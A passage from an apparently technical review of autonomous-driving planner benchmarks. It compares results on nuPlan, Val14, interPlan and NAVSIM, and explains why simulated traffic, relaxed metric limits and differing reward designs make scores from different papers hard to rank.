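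In tests of about 15 seconds, every planner caused a collision in at least roughly a tenth of the scenes. The recorded human drives caused none in replayed traffic, partly because Canevaro and colleagues had removed scenes in which the recorded drive counted as an at-fault collision. They also relaxed several of nuPlan's limits. For example, a car could stray up to 3 metres beyond the drivable area, instead of 0.3, before it counted as a violation. With the original limits, the human drives would have scored about 65 instead of 90. The 1,182 scenes are not fully independent, because the time windows overlap and one window can supply several scenes with different cars as the ego vehicle.

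The benchmark provides good evidence that high scores on familiar roads conceal large differences between planners. It provides less evidence about why CaRL did well. Random exploration during training may have taught CaRL to recover from errors, but its rewards also resemble nuPlan's score, and it had practised in both kinds of traffic. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work. None of the five planners chooses actions using an uncertainty set, a lower confidence bound or ensemble disagreement, so the results do not show whether those methods would have done better.

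### Other current benchmarks

Changing only the simulated drivers can reverse the ranking of two planners. Peng and colleagues used a learned model instead of IDM to drive the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle, which made their behaviour more varied and realistic. On nuPlan's set of difficult scenes, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner by 75.2 to 68.8 in IDM traffic but lost by 67.3 to 75.7 in the learned traffic. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead. The reversal suggests that IDM traffic favours planners built on IDM. The learned traffic may favour planners that imitate people, because it also imitates them.

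Peng and colleagues also report the share of scenes in which every main component of the score is above 0.5. On the difficult scenes, this share was 67% for PlanTF, 65% for Diffusion Planner and 47% for PDM-Closed. PlanTF therefore drove acceptably in every respect most often, although another planner had the highest average score.

*TerraZero* (2026) compares rule-based, imitation, hybrid and reinforcement-learning planners on Val14, nuPlan's most widely used test set. All use the same low-level controller, which removes one source of unfairness. But Distelzweig and colleagues describe Val14's 1,118 scenes as mostly basic driving, where robust and nominal planners would often do the same thing. NAVSIM v2, a benchmark for systems that drive from camera images, has a second stage that starts from perturbed situations. *DIVER* (2025) presents its NAVSIM results as closed-loop, whereas Peng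 and colleagues list NAVSIM's traffic as non-reactive.

None of these benchmarks covers every family of methods for model uncertainty. No shared test has yet compared a worst-case planner, an adversarially trained policy, a lower confidence bound, an ensemble planner and a fallback scheme in the same traffic with the same computing budget.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

One paper may report a lower collision rate than another only because its traffic was easier. HyPlan's crash rate is more than three times that of the intersection method of Yu, Li and colleagues, but HyPlan was tested on deliberately critical scenes. CARNOVEL and the left-turn tests differ from both of those tests in their roads, traffic and time limits.

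Returns are even less comparable because each study designs its own reward. *DriveMLP* (2026) lists how rewards differ among reinforcement-learning baselines for recorded traffic. Waymax's reward penalises collisions and leaving the road, and V-Max's also covers speed limits, lane-keeping and comfort. *DriveMLP* rewards only closeness to a reference path.

The same planner can have different reported scores on the same benchmark. *CaRL* (2025) reports 90.6 for its planner on Val14 with IDM traffic, while Canevaro and colleagues measured 93.1. *TerraZero* reports 93.8 for GIGAFLOW on this test, which is 3.2 points above CaRL's score in the first case but only 0.7 above it in the second. Papers can also use different sets of scenes under the same benchmark name. *Shift & Drift* lists 80 scenes for interPlan, a set of rare situations built on nuPlan, but *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving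 Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) used a full version with 335.

Rerunning the planners in one simulator would solve most of these problems, but this is often impractical. The *CaRL* study needed different baselines for CARLA and nuPlan because each existing planner's code worked with only one of the two.
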